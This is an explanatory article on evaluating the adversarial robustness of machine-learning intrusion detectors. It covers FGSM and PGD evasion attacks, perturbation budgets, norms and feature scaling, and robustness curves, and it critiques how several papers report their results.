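# Measuring the adversarial robustness of AI-based intrusion detection: how attack strength, perturbation budget and iteration count change the result

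## What accuracy under attack measures

An intrusion detection system (a "detector") monitors network traffic and labels it benign or malicious. Many detectors now use a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples, and these models often label more than 99% of a test set correctly. But someone who sends malicious traffic can alter it until the model mislabels it, and an ordinary test set contains no such traffic. Researchers therefore run a second test, in which an attack algorithm changes each test example slightly in a direction likely to cause a mistake. The share of examples the detector still labels correctly is its accuracy under attack. This figure depends on the attack as well as the detector, but papers often present it as the detector's robustness.

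Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the details of the test. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained three detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.23 million records of traffic from Internet-of-Things devices. The detector they call a CNN (convolutional neural network) is a stack of six fully connected layers with 256 units each and contains no convolution. It labels 99.1% of records correctly on unaltered test traffic. The table gives the accuracy of this detector and a second one, an LSTM, under two attack algorithms, FGSM and PGD, at three sizes of permitted change (epsilon, or ε).

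| Detector | Attack | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | FGSM | 99.1% | 95.5% | 56.1% | 49.5% |
| CNN | PGD, 40 steps | 99.1% | 85.4% | 45.3% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | FGSM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| LSTM | PGD, 40 steps | 99.4% | 68.6% | 49.0% | 29.6% |

The same trained model can score 95.5% or 28.7% depending on the test, and both figures are valid. PGD at ε = 0.05 reduces the CNN's accuracy to 45.3%, while FGSM with twice the perturbation budget (ε = 0.1) reduces it only to 49.5%. The LSTM shows the same pattern, with 49.0% under PGD and 51.3% under FGSM.

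The ranking of the two detectors moves as well. At ε = 0.01 the CNN leads by 10.5 percentage points under FGSM and by 16.8 under PGD. At ε = 0.05 the LSTM leads, by 2.2 and 3.7 points, and it is still slightly ahead at ε = 0.1. Raj and colleagues recommend the CNN for production use, and the 95.5% in their abstract comes from the smallest ε and the weaker attack. A reader who had only the ε = 0.05 column would pick the LSTM. (Their third detector, a random forest, fell to 26.8% at the smallest ε, under an attack computed on the CNN.)

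### Flows, evasion and what the attacker knows

Both networks take flows as input, not packets. A flow is a record that summarises one network connection in numbers, such as its duration, the number of packets sent each way, their sizes, and the gaps between them. Raj and colleagues use 30 of these numbers, or features, per flow. They rescale each feature by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for every feature, whatever its original units. They train on 80% of the flows and keep 246,283 for testing. Each flow belongs to one of twelve classes, which are benign traffic and eleven kinds of attack. The attack classes range in size from 88,270 test flows (port scans) to one (ARP spoofing). Accuracy is the share of test flows that a network assigns to the correct class.

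The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is designed for sequences, with gates that control what it carries over from one time step to the next. Here it receives all 30 features as a single time step, so it has nothing to carry over. Both networks in the comparison therefore take the same flat list of numbers as input. Neither was trained on attacked flows.

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines evasion by the adversarial example it produces, a modified test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training. The similarity required of an adversarial example is usually quantified by a budget, ε, which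 is the most the attack may change each feature, up or down. This is a limit in the maximum norm, or $L_\infty$.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box access is unrealistic for most intruders, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that studying it tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet. Raj and colleagues use white-box access to attack both of their networks. They edit the 30 rescaled numbers directly, without checking that real traffic could produce the edited record.

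### FGSM and PGD

An attack algorithm keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input data to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed data. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Attacks use the loss instead of accuracy because the predicted label stays the same under almost every tiny change to the input and then switches abruptly, so accuracy provides no useful gradient to follow.

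Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original flow, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a list of 30 slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises. The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is zero). Multiplying by ε then gives a step that moves every feature with a non-zero slope by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The sizes of the slopes are not needed because the budget limits each feature separately, so moving one feature less does not let another move more. As long as the slopes stay constant over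 the step, this raises the loss as much as the budget allows.

The slopes hold only near $x$, though. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and works out the slopes again at each new point. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

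where $x^t$ is the flow after $t$ steps, α is the step size and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection: if a step has carried the flow outside the permitted region, the projection moves it to the nearest point inside. With a limit of ε per feature this is plain clipping. A feature that has gone past its original value plus ε returns to its original value plus ε, and the others stay where they are.

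Raj and colleagues run PGD for 40 steps of size ε/4, starting from the unaltered flow. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the same FGSM formula and the same kind of perturbation limit, but starts PGD from a random point within the limit and usually takes smaller steps. The two searches can therefore end at different points, even though both papers call them PGD.

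### A worst case, and why an attack can only bound it

The contribution of Mądry and colleagues that matters most for measurement is the separation of the set from the search. They first fix the allowed set, meaning all the altered versions of an input that the attacker is supposed to be able to produce. In the tests above this is a 30-dimensional box centred on the flow, with sides of length 2ε. They then define the training goal by the worst point of that set:

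$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker tries to find the inner maximum, while adversarial training addresses the outer minimum by training the model on attacked examples. FGSM and PGD are two ways to approximate the inner maximum, and the formula does not depend on either.

To measure a finished detector one can drop the outer part and count mistakes in place of loss. Write $f$ for the detector, $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ for the box around the $i$-th of $n$ test flows, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a marker that equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Then robust accuracy is

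$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

A flow adds to this sum only if the detector labels it correctly at every point of its box. One bad point anywhere, and the flow counts as lost. An attack, by contrast, delivers a single point $a(x_i)$ for each flow, and accuracy under attack is

$$A(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

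Since $a(x_i)$ lies inside the box, the minimum over the box can't be larger than the value at $a(x_i)$. This holds for each flow, so it holds for the average: $R(\epsilon) \le A(\epsilon)$. The argument requires only that the attack stay inside the box. Any such attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, though a weaker attack tends to give a looser bound. The gap $A(\epsilon) - R(\epsilon)$ is the share of flows for which the box contains a mistake but the attack failed to find one.

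The gap between accuracy under a particular attack and accuracy under the worst possible attack is usually unknown. A box in 30 dimensions has $2^{30}$ corners, more than a billion, as well as all the points between them. FGSM tries one corner, and PGD with 40 steps follows one path of 40 points. Mądry and colleagues conceded that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging example, but they found evidence that PGD comes close on image classifiers. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from networks that classify digits and small photographs, and they allowed that isolated worse points might exist. Eight years later, Vassilev and colleagues described a field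 in which stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that had passed weaker ones. The conjecture is therefore a reason to prefer PGD to FGSM, but it is weak support for treating a PGD score as the true worst-case accuracy.

Every altered flow within 0.05 of the original is also within 0.1 of it, so robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. Readers can use this to check a published table without running another attack. PGD showed that the CNN's robust accuracy at 0.05 is at most 45.3%, so its robust accuracy at 0.1 is also at most 45.3%, and the FGSM figure of 49.5% at 0.1 is at least 4.2 points too high. The PGD run at 0.1 showed that the FGSM figure is at least 20.8 points too high.

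The error rate under a particular attack is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, or equivalently, accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Raj and colleagues instead describe their white-box setting as "an upper bound on vulnerability" and add that a model which withstands white-box attacks must resist weaker black-box ones. This is roughly true of the best possible white-box attack, which is at least as damaging as any other because a white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and do whatever a black-box attacker can. It isn't true of every white-box algorithm. FGSM and PGD had identical knowledge of the CNN, but at ε = 0.1 the CNN misclassified 50.5% of flows under FGSM and 71.3% under PGD.

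### A linear detector by hand

For one kind of model the gap closes completely, and the arithmetic fits on a few lines. Take a detector that computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and labels the flow malicious when the score is above zero. Suppose it labels a malicious flow correctly. The margin $m$ is the absolute value of the score, here just the score itself. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each feature, with $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$, and the score changes by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. No single term of this sum can be lower than $-\epsilon |w_i|$, and the term reaches that value when $\delta_i = -\epsilon \operatorname{sign}(w_i)$. The features don't interact, so the attacker can have the lowest value of every term at once. The lowest score in the box is therefore

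$$m - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

and the label flips exactly when $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| > m$. The case of a benign flow is the mirror image.

Suppose a detector uses three features with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, so that the absolute weights add up to 3.5, and a malicious flow has a score of 0.35. The flow's critical budget is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. At ε = 0.05, the attacker can lower the score only to 0.175, and the detector still flags the flow. At ε = 0.12, the attacker can lower it to −0.07, and the detector classifies the flow as benign.

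FGSM finds this worst point in its one step. The slope of the loss with respect to feature $i$ is a negative number times $w_i$, so its sign is $-\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$, which is the best move above. PGD finds the same signs at every step, so it reaches the same corner and stays there. Goodfellow and colleagues call FGSM exact for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They also showed that the sum of absolute weights can make the attack very damaging when there are many features. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after FGSM moved each pixel by a quarter of its range. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. With 30 weights of size 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the worst case shifts the score by 1.5, while random signs typically shift it by less than 0.3. Raj and colleagues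 also tested their detectors with random Gaussian noise, but a good result on that test would be little evidence of robustness in the worst case.

For a linear detector with two labels, one can compute robust accuracy directly from the margins $m$, without running an attack. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test flows that the detector labels correctly with $m > \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, leaving exact ties aside. With twelve labels, the true class must score higher than each of the other eleven throughout the box, so each flow needs eleven such checks, with the difference between two classes' weights in place of $w$. FGSM follows a single blend of those eleven directions, so it can miss a label change that one of them alone would have produced.

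### What curvature does to a one-step attack

Now suppose that the score is curved and depends on only one feature. When the attacker raises that feature by $u$, the score of a malicious flow becomes $0.2 - 10u + 100u^2$. At $u = 0$ the score is 0.2 and falling, so FGSM raises the feature by the full budget. With ε = 0.05 the score drops to −0.05 and the flow evades detection. With ε = 0.1 the score returns to 0.2 and the detector still flags the flow. The larger budget makes the attack fail because FGSM steps past the minimum at $u = 0.05$. PGD with the same budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.025 reaches that minimum on its second step and stops there because the slope is zero, so the flow evades detection. On a model like this, accuracy under FGSM can rise as ε rises, which robust accuracy can never do.

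The CNN of Raj and colleagues uses ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Once trained, such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions and the class scores within each region are plain weighted sums like the one above. FGSM computes the slopes in the region containing the original flow, and those slopes may be wrong in the region where the altered flow lands. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks of this type behave nearly linearly, and they offered the success of FGSM as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later checked this directly by tracing which regions lie on the line from an input to its FGSM version. It found that the two points sit in different regions, and that the line between them crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction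 does. A one-step attack therefore moves in a direction where the slopes it computed at the start become outdated sooner than they would in a random direction.

This probably explains most of the diagonal in the table, where PGD at ε = 0.05 beat FGSM at ε = 0.1. That could not have happened on a two-label linear detector, because FGSM shifts the score as far as ε allows, and doubling ε doubles that shift.

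### Two kinds of change in the number

Changing ε and changing the attack both move the score, so they look alike in a table of results, but only ε changes the quantity being measured. $R(0.05)$ and $R(0.1)$ are different quantities, and which one matters depends on how much the attacker can really change. For the CNN at ε = 0.05, FGSM gives 56.1% and PGD gives 45.3%. These are two estimates of $R(0.05)$. The lower one is closer, and the true value may be lower still. The number of PGD steps is part of the attack, since more steps search the same box more thoroughly. Saying that a detector "is 95% robust at ε = 0.01 under FGSM" mixes the two, because ε is part of the claim, while FGSM only indicates how hard someone tried to refute it.

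The error from the attack is also much larger than the sampling error. With 246,283 test flows, the sampling error in accuracy is about a tenth of a percentage point, assuming the flows are independent. Replacing FGSM with PGD lowered the CNN's measured accuracy by 10.1, 10.8 and 20.8 points at the three budgets, and a larger test set would not have reduced these differences.

Comparisons between detectors are less reliable than single scores, because two upper bounds don't show which true value is higher. At ε = 0.1, the LSTM's 29.6% and the CNN's 28.7% differ by less than a point, while changing the attack moved each score by more than 20 points, so these results don't show which detector is more robust. At ε = 0.01, the CNN leads by 16.8 points under PGD and also leads under FGSM, so it is probably the more robust of the two at that budget. Proving this would require a lower bound for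 the CNN above 68.6%, the LSTM's upper bound.

A lower bound requires a proof that covers every point of the box, which no attack can supply. Raj and colleagues list a "certified robustness" measure named after CLEVER, an existing method for estimating the smallest change that makes a given model fail, but their formula for it is the average distance between pairs of flows in the same class. The formula doesn't include the detector, so its value would be the same for the CNN, the LSTM or any other model, and it can't give a lower bound for any of them.

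An upper bound on robust accuracy settles a comparison when it is below the other classifier's exact value. A program that ignores its input and always answers "port scan" scores 35.8% on this test set. No perturbation changes its answer, so its robust accuracy is 35.8% at every ε. The CNN's robust accuracy is at most 28.7% at ε = 0.1, so by this measure it is certainly worse than that program at this budget.

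## The perturbation budget: what epsilon means for network traffic

To interpret an epsilon of 0.1, a reader needs to know how the paper measures the distance between two flows and how it scales their features. Intrusion-detection studies differ on both. For Raj and colleagues, ε = 0.1 lets every feature move by a tenth of its standard deviation. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) uses budgets from 0.04 to 0.15, but applies them to the combined change in 76 features that each range from 0 to 1. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), ε = 0.1 moves a malicious flow a tenth of the way towards the average benign flow, and ε = 1 moves it all the way. Comparing these papers' scores by ε would therefore be meaningless.

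### Three norms

Write $\delta_i$ for the change in feature $i$ and $d$ for the number of features. Most papers measure the size of the whole change with one of three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The $L_0$ norm counts the features that changed, regardless of the size of each change. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double the count, but it is usually called one. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. If an attacker moves one feature by 0.3 and three others by 0.1 each, the $L_0$ norm is 4, the $L_2$ norm is about 0.35 and the $L_\infty$ norm is 0.3.

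With many features, an $L_\infty$ budget allows a much larger total change than an $L_2$ budget of the same size. If each of $d$ features changes by at most $\epsilon$, the squared changes sum to at most $d\epsilon^2$, so the $L_2$ distance can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. An attack reaches this limit when it moves every feature by the full $\epsilon$, as FGSM normally does. With 30 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the $L_2$ distance between the altered flow and the original can be about 0.55, more than five times what an $L_2$ budget of 0.1 allows.

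The same arithmetic places an $L_2$ budget between two $L_\infty$ budgets. The largest $L_2$ budget in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations* is 0.15 over 76 features, which lets an attacker change one feature by 0.15 or every feature by about 0.017. Robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at least as high as under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.15, and no higher than under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.017. This interval is wide, but *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) derived the general inequalities and showed that they are tight, so no narrower interval holds for all models.

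For a linear detector, the choice of norm matters much less. Göpfert and colleagues proved that switching norms only rescales the ε axis by a constant. The three-feature detector with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a score of 0.35 had a critical $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. In the $L_2$ norm, the critical budget is the score divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights, or 0.35 / 2.29 ≈ 0.15, and every other flow's critical budget grows by the same factor of 1.53. This does not hold for curved boundaries. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, all at $L_2$ distance 1 from it. Under an $L_2$ budget, every point can reach the boundary once ε reaches 1, but their $L_\infty$ distances vary, so under an $L_\infty$ budget they reach it at different values of ε.

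An $L_0$ budget also needs a limit on how much each feature can change. Against the linear detector above, an attacker who may change only one feature, by any amount, can evade detection by lowering the first feature by slightly more than 0.175. Lowering that feature far enough works for any flow. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for attacking classifiers of tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as flow records. It objects to using either kind of limit alone, because $L_0$ attacks can change a few features enormously, while $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ attacks can change nearly all of them.

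### One flow on three scales

Detectors seldom receive features in their original units, and attacks usually apply the budget after rescaling. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the data and divides by the range, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) uses it partly to keep features with large numeric ranges from dominating the perturbations. Z-scoring is the rescaling by mean and standard deviation that Raj and colleagues use. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, takes a logarithm before standardising. For a non-negative feature $x$ this is

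$$z = \frac{\log(1+x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logged values. A change of ε in $z$ multiplies or divides $1+x$ by $e^{\epsilon\sigma}$.

Suppose flow durations in the training data range from 0 to 120 seconds with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the logarithms of those durations in microseconds have a standard deviation of 3.3. The table shows the changes in duration that ε = 0.1 permits for a 50-millisecond flow and a one-minute flow.

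| Scale | Change at ε = 0.1 | Range for the 50 ms flow | Range for the 60 s flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 12 s up or down | 0 to 12.05 s | 48 to 72 s |
| Z-score | 3 s up or down | 0 to 3.05 s | 57 to 63 s |
| Standardised log | a factor of 1.39 up or down | 36 to 70 ms | 43 to 83 s |

On the short flow, the same ε allows an extra 12 seconds, 3 seconds or about 20 milliseconds, depending on the scale. Limiting a min-max attack to 20 milliseconds would require ε ≈ 0.00016, about 600 times smaller. But no constant factor converts one scale into another, because the order changes on the long flow, where the log scale allows the largest change of the three.

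A log scale suits some features and an additive scale suits others. Flow statistics span many orders of magnitude, and an attacker who halves a program's sending rate changes them in proportion to their size, which suits the log scale. An additive scale better describes a deliberate delay, because an attacker who can wait three seconds before closing a connection can do so whether it has been open for 50 milliseconds or a minute.

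The log scale also depends on the original unit. The 1 in $\log(1+x)$ avoids the logarithm of zero, and it is negligible when a 50-millisecond duration is recorded as 50,000 microseconds. If the same duration is recorded as 0.05 seconds, the 1 is much larger than the duration, and the scale is close to linear for every flow shorter than about a second.

A worse problem with min-max scaling is that the two most extreme flows set its unit. One connection of 1,200 seconds in the training data would raise the permitted change from 12 seconds to 120 for every flow, although the attacker is no more capable. Standard deviations are steadier, but long tails distort them too. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, removed outliers from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a standard intrusion-detection dataset, and standardised it, but the rescaled features still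 spanned roughly −1,000 to 1,000. For a feature that reaches 1,000, a budget of 0.1 is a ten-thousandth of the distance from its mean to its largest value.

Raj and colleagues wrongly describe ε = 0.01 as "1% of the normalized feature range". Their features are z-scored, so it is 1% of a standard deviation. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range, so the permitted change is at most 0.5% of the range, and much less when the feature has long tails. For the durations above, it would be 0.3 seconds, while 1% of the range is 1.2 seconds. The CNN's 95.5% at this budget therefore describes resistance to a change at most half the size the paper claims. Raj and colleagues also describe everything up to 0.1 as "modest changes" that an attacker could plausibly make, but then describe 0.1 as an aggressive attack that significantly alters the flow, and converting the budget to seconds and bytes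 would have shown which description fits.

### Budgets in raw units

Zaro does give the conversion. The study trains four detectors on a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, another standard dataset, and lets the attacks change 42 of 82 features. For the median feature among those 42, an attack may multiply the value (strictly, one plus the value) by up to 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. Because ε is measured on a log scale, doubling it squares the factor, so ε = 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.4.

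Zaro treats budgets up to 0.2 as realistic because they at most roughly double a typical feature, which an attacker who controls the sending rate and packet sizes could plausibly do. At ε = 0.5 a typical feature can change fivefold, which is too much for that argument, so Zaro uses this budget only as a stress test and leaves it out of the headline robustness score. Some features can change more than the typical one. At ε = 0.2 the middle half of the features have factors between 1.4 and 2.8, so about a quarter of all features can nearly triple or more. At ε = 0.5 about a quarter can change by a factor of 13 or more.

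The choice of cut-off determines how robust the neural detectors appear. The next table gives the share of malicious flows that two of them still flag under SimBA. This attack changes one feature at a time and keeps the changes that lower the detector's score. The 1D-CNN is a convolutional network, and the FT-Transformer applies the attention mechanism used in language models to tabular data. Zaro set both alarm thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%.

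| ε | Median factor | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1.4 | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 18.7% | 66.7% |

The 1D-CNN looks fairly robust if Zaro's reasoning is right. But if an attacker could triple a typical feature, the budget should be about 0.34, which Zaro did not test. The table shows only that worst-case detection at that budget can't exceed 90.9%, and the result at 0.5 suggests that it may be far lower.

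With min-max scaling the conversion is simpler, but whether a budget is realistic depends more on the flow. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) explains that ε = 0.05 means 5% of each feature's range in the training data, or 5,000 bytes for byte counts with a range of about 100,000. The paper considers budgets below 0.15 plausible for most flow statistics, since an application can shape its own traffic, and uses 0.30 to 0.50 to explore an upper limit. But 5,000 extra bytes make a 500-byte flow eleven times as large and a 90,000-byte flow only about 6% larger, so a paper that calls a min-max budget realistic should specify for which flows.

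### Robust accuracy as a curve

Once the norm and the scale are fixed, each test flow has a smallest successful change: the shortest distance $r_i$ to an altered version that the detector mislabels. If the detector already mislabels the original, $r_i = 0$. A flow withstands a budget of ε exactly when its smallest successful change is larger than ε, so robust accuracy is

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{\#\{i : r_i > \epsilon\}}{n}$$

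The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and can only fall as ε grows, because a flow stops counting as correct once ε reaches its $r_i$ and doesn't count at any larger ε. Göpfert and colleagues proposed plotting the whole curve instead of reporting a score at one ε, though they plot the error rate, which rises as robust accuracy falls.

For a linear detector the curve is exact, because each $r_i$ can be calculated from the margin. For a neural network, attacks give only upper bounds on $r_i$, so a curve drawn from them lies on or above the true one. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) draws such curves for image classifiers and other models, and names computing time as the main drawback.

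Now compare two detectors on five flows, all of which both label correctly before any attack.

| | Smallest successful changes | R(0.05) | R(0.10) | R(0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.03, 0.04, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Detector B | 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 | 100% | 20% | 0% |

Detector B has perfect accuracy at ε = 0.05, but detector A is three times as accurate at ε = 0.10. Their accuracy curves cross between the two budgets because A has two fragile flows and three sturdy ones, while all of B's flows are at middling distances. Both measurements are correct, so a paper that reported only one budget could make either detector look better, depending on which budget it used.

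The area under the curve equals the average size of the smallest successful change, which is 0.108 for A and 0.082 for B, so A is more robust by this measure. But the area gives every budget equal weight, including those too large for any attacker to use. If real attackers can't go beyond 0.05, only the part of the curve up to 0.05 matters, and B is more robust there.

Crossings also happen with real models. Risse and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with $L_\infty$ budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 of the colour range. Among four methods meant to produce robust models, adversarial training had the lowest error at the smallest budget (38%), but came third at the middle one (68%) and last at the largest (92%). They also proved that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse any number of times as the budget grows. For any two finite lists of budgets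 with no budget in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first list and the other is better at every budget in the second. Changing the norm can also create a crossing. In one of their examples, two linear classifiers cross under $L_2$ but never under $L_\infty$.

In intrusion detection, the CNN and LSTM tested by Raj and colleagues swap ranks between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. A budget can also be too small to reveal differences between detectors, which is a separate problem that appears in the results of elShehaby and Matrawy. They used FGSM to attack five fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers. At ε = 0.02, every network still flagged at least 99.9% of malicious flows. At ε = 0.1, the shares were 70.0%, 53.3%, 28.5%, 32.5% and zero, from the shallowest network to the deepest. The three-layer network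 led the four-layer one at ε = 0.06 and trailed it by almost 11 points at 0.08, but its lead was only 0.2 points (95.6% to 95.4%), too small to count as a real crossing.

Testing only at the budget used in training would also miss overfitting to that budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of models trained for robustness on two image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, bend near the training budget. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting. Training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough to withstand attacks at that ε, with little protection beyond it.

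### When no one is looking at the data

Image researchers usually justify a small budget on the grounds that a person should see no difference between the original and altered photographs, and so should give both the same label. But Risse and colleagues observed that even for common image datasets, the standard budgets had emerged without anyone stating reasons for them.

The imperceptibility argument fails for flow records. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, explain why with a fraud detector that sees a payment's amount and the device that sent it. They ask whether a change from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or a change from an Android phone to an iPhone, and the questions have no sensible answer. They add that imperceptibility may be beside the point, because a thief who raises the amount to $2,000 and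 still evades detection has succeeded, however visible the change. Network traffic is similar, because the attacker has to get past a program and a malicious flow remains malicious however much its statistics change. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations* nonetheless gives imperceptibility in the rescaled feature space as a reason for its range of budgets.

A weaker version of the argument holds. A second monitoring system or a human analyst may notice a flow with bizarre statistics even if the model under test misses it, so attackers have some reason to stay close to ordinary traffic. The relevant distance is then to ordinary traffic, not to the attacker's original flow. *A Three-Axis Stress Test* comes closer to this by moving each flow towards the benign average. However, its ε is a relative budget, so a flow that starts far from the average moves further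 than one that starts close. The method also tests one point per ε instead of everything up to that point, so a flow that evades detection at 0.4 could in principle be caught again at 0.6.

Some papers set the budget by its effect on attack success. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, looks for the ε at which an attack's success rate stops rising, then adopts the most frequent such value across its models and datasets (0.3 for both FGSM and PGD). This is a reasonable way to compare attacks, since each gets a large enough budget to be effective, but it is a poor way to judge a detector. Success rates against a more robust detector will tend to level off at a larger ε, so the rule would give that detector a harder test. The resulting ε also doesn't measure what an attacker can do.

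Epsilon can instead be judged against the distance between classes in the data. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest examples of different classes. In the $L_\infty$ norm, with every feature between 0 and 1, it was 0.88 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 0.07 for German traffic signs, so they consider ε = 0.3 reasonable for the digits and impossible for the signs. Once ε reaches half the distance between two examples of different classes, their midpoint is within ε of both, so no classifier can be right everywhere within ε of each example. In traffic data the distance can be zero. Zaro discarded 28 flows, 14 benign and 14 port scans, because identical feature values appeared under both labels. For intrusion detection, the distance between classes limits what any detector could achieve with the given features, but it doesn't limit the attacker, who would benefit from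 producing a flow identical to a benign one.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) replace the hard limit with a gradual one. They try out their tool, AURORA, on an intrusion detector. AURORA measures how far each altered record has moved and compares that distance with a threshold, which is the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features, plus 2 for each categorical feature. Evasions within the threshold count fully. At one and a half times the threshold they count for 0.55, and at twice the threshold for 0.1.

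The gradual penalty avoids a sharp cutoff at an arbitrary ε, but the threshold is not obviously tied to plausibility. The threshold is the sum of the medians, whereas the distance is Euclidean. With 40 numerical features of equal median and no categorical ones, an attacker could move every feature by more than six times its median and stay within the threshold. The weighting also improves a detector's score when an attack makes a larger change than it needs, because Silva and colleagues discount that evasion even though the smallest change that would evade the detector is the same.

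### Budgets as attacker cost

Kireev and colleagues propose a budget $\epsilon$ that limits the attack's cost in money or effort. They define a function $c(x, x')$ that gives the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, and allow every feasible $x'$ with $c(x, x') \le \epsilon$. Unlike an $L_\infty$ limit, this function can assign different costs to an increase and a decrease, handle categories as easily as numbers, and add up the costs of several changes. The robustness curve can still be used, because a larger budget still permits everything a smaller one did. It now gives the share of flows whose cheapest successful evasion costs more than $\epsilon$.

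A second version also accounts for the attacker's gain $g$. The attacker goes ahead only if $g$ minus the cost is at least some margin $\tau$. If the gain depends only on the original example, each example has its own budget, $\epsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau$, which is larger for more valuable attacks. In experiments on three datasets with economic or social stakes, Kireev and colleagues found that defences which treat every example as equally important can reduce robustness against attackers who value some examples more than others.

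They argue that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's costs needs only a lower bound on them. If the defender assumes that each change costs no more than it really does, the set of changes that look affordable includes all those that really are, so a detector that withstands the larger set also withstands the real one. This approach is pessimistic, because a defender who knows little must set the costs near zero, and then almost every feasible change counts as affordable.

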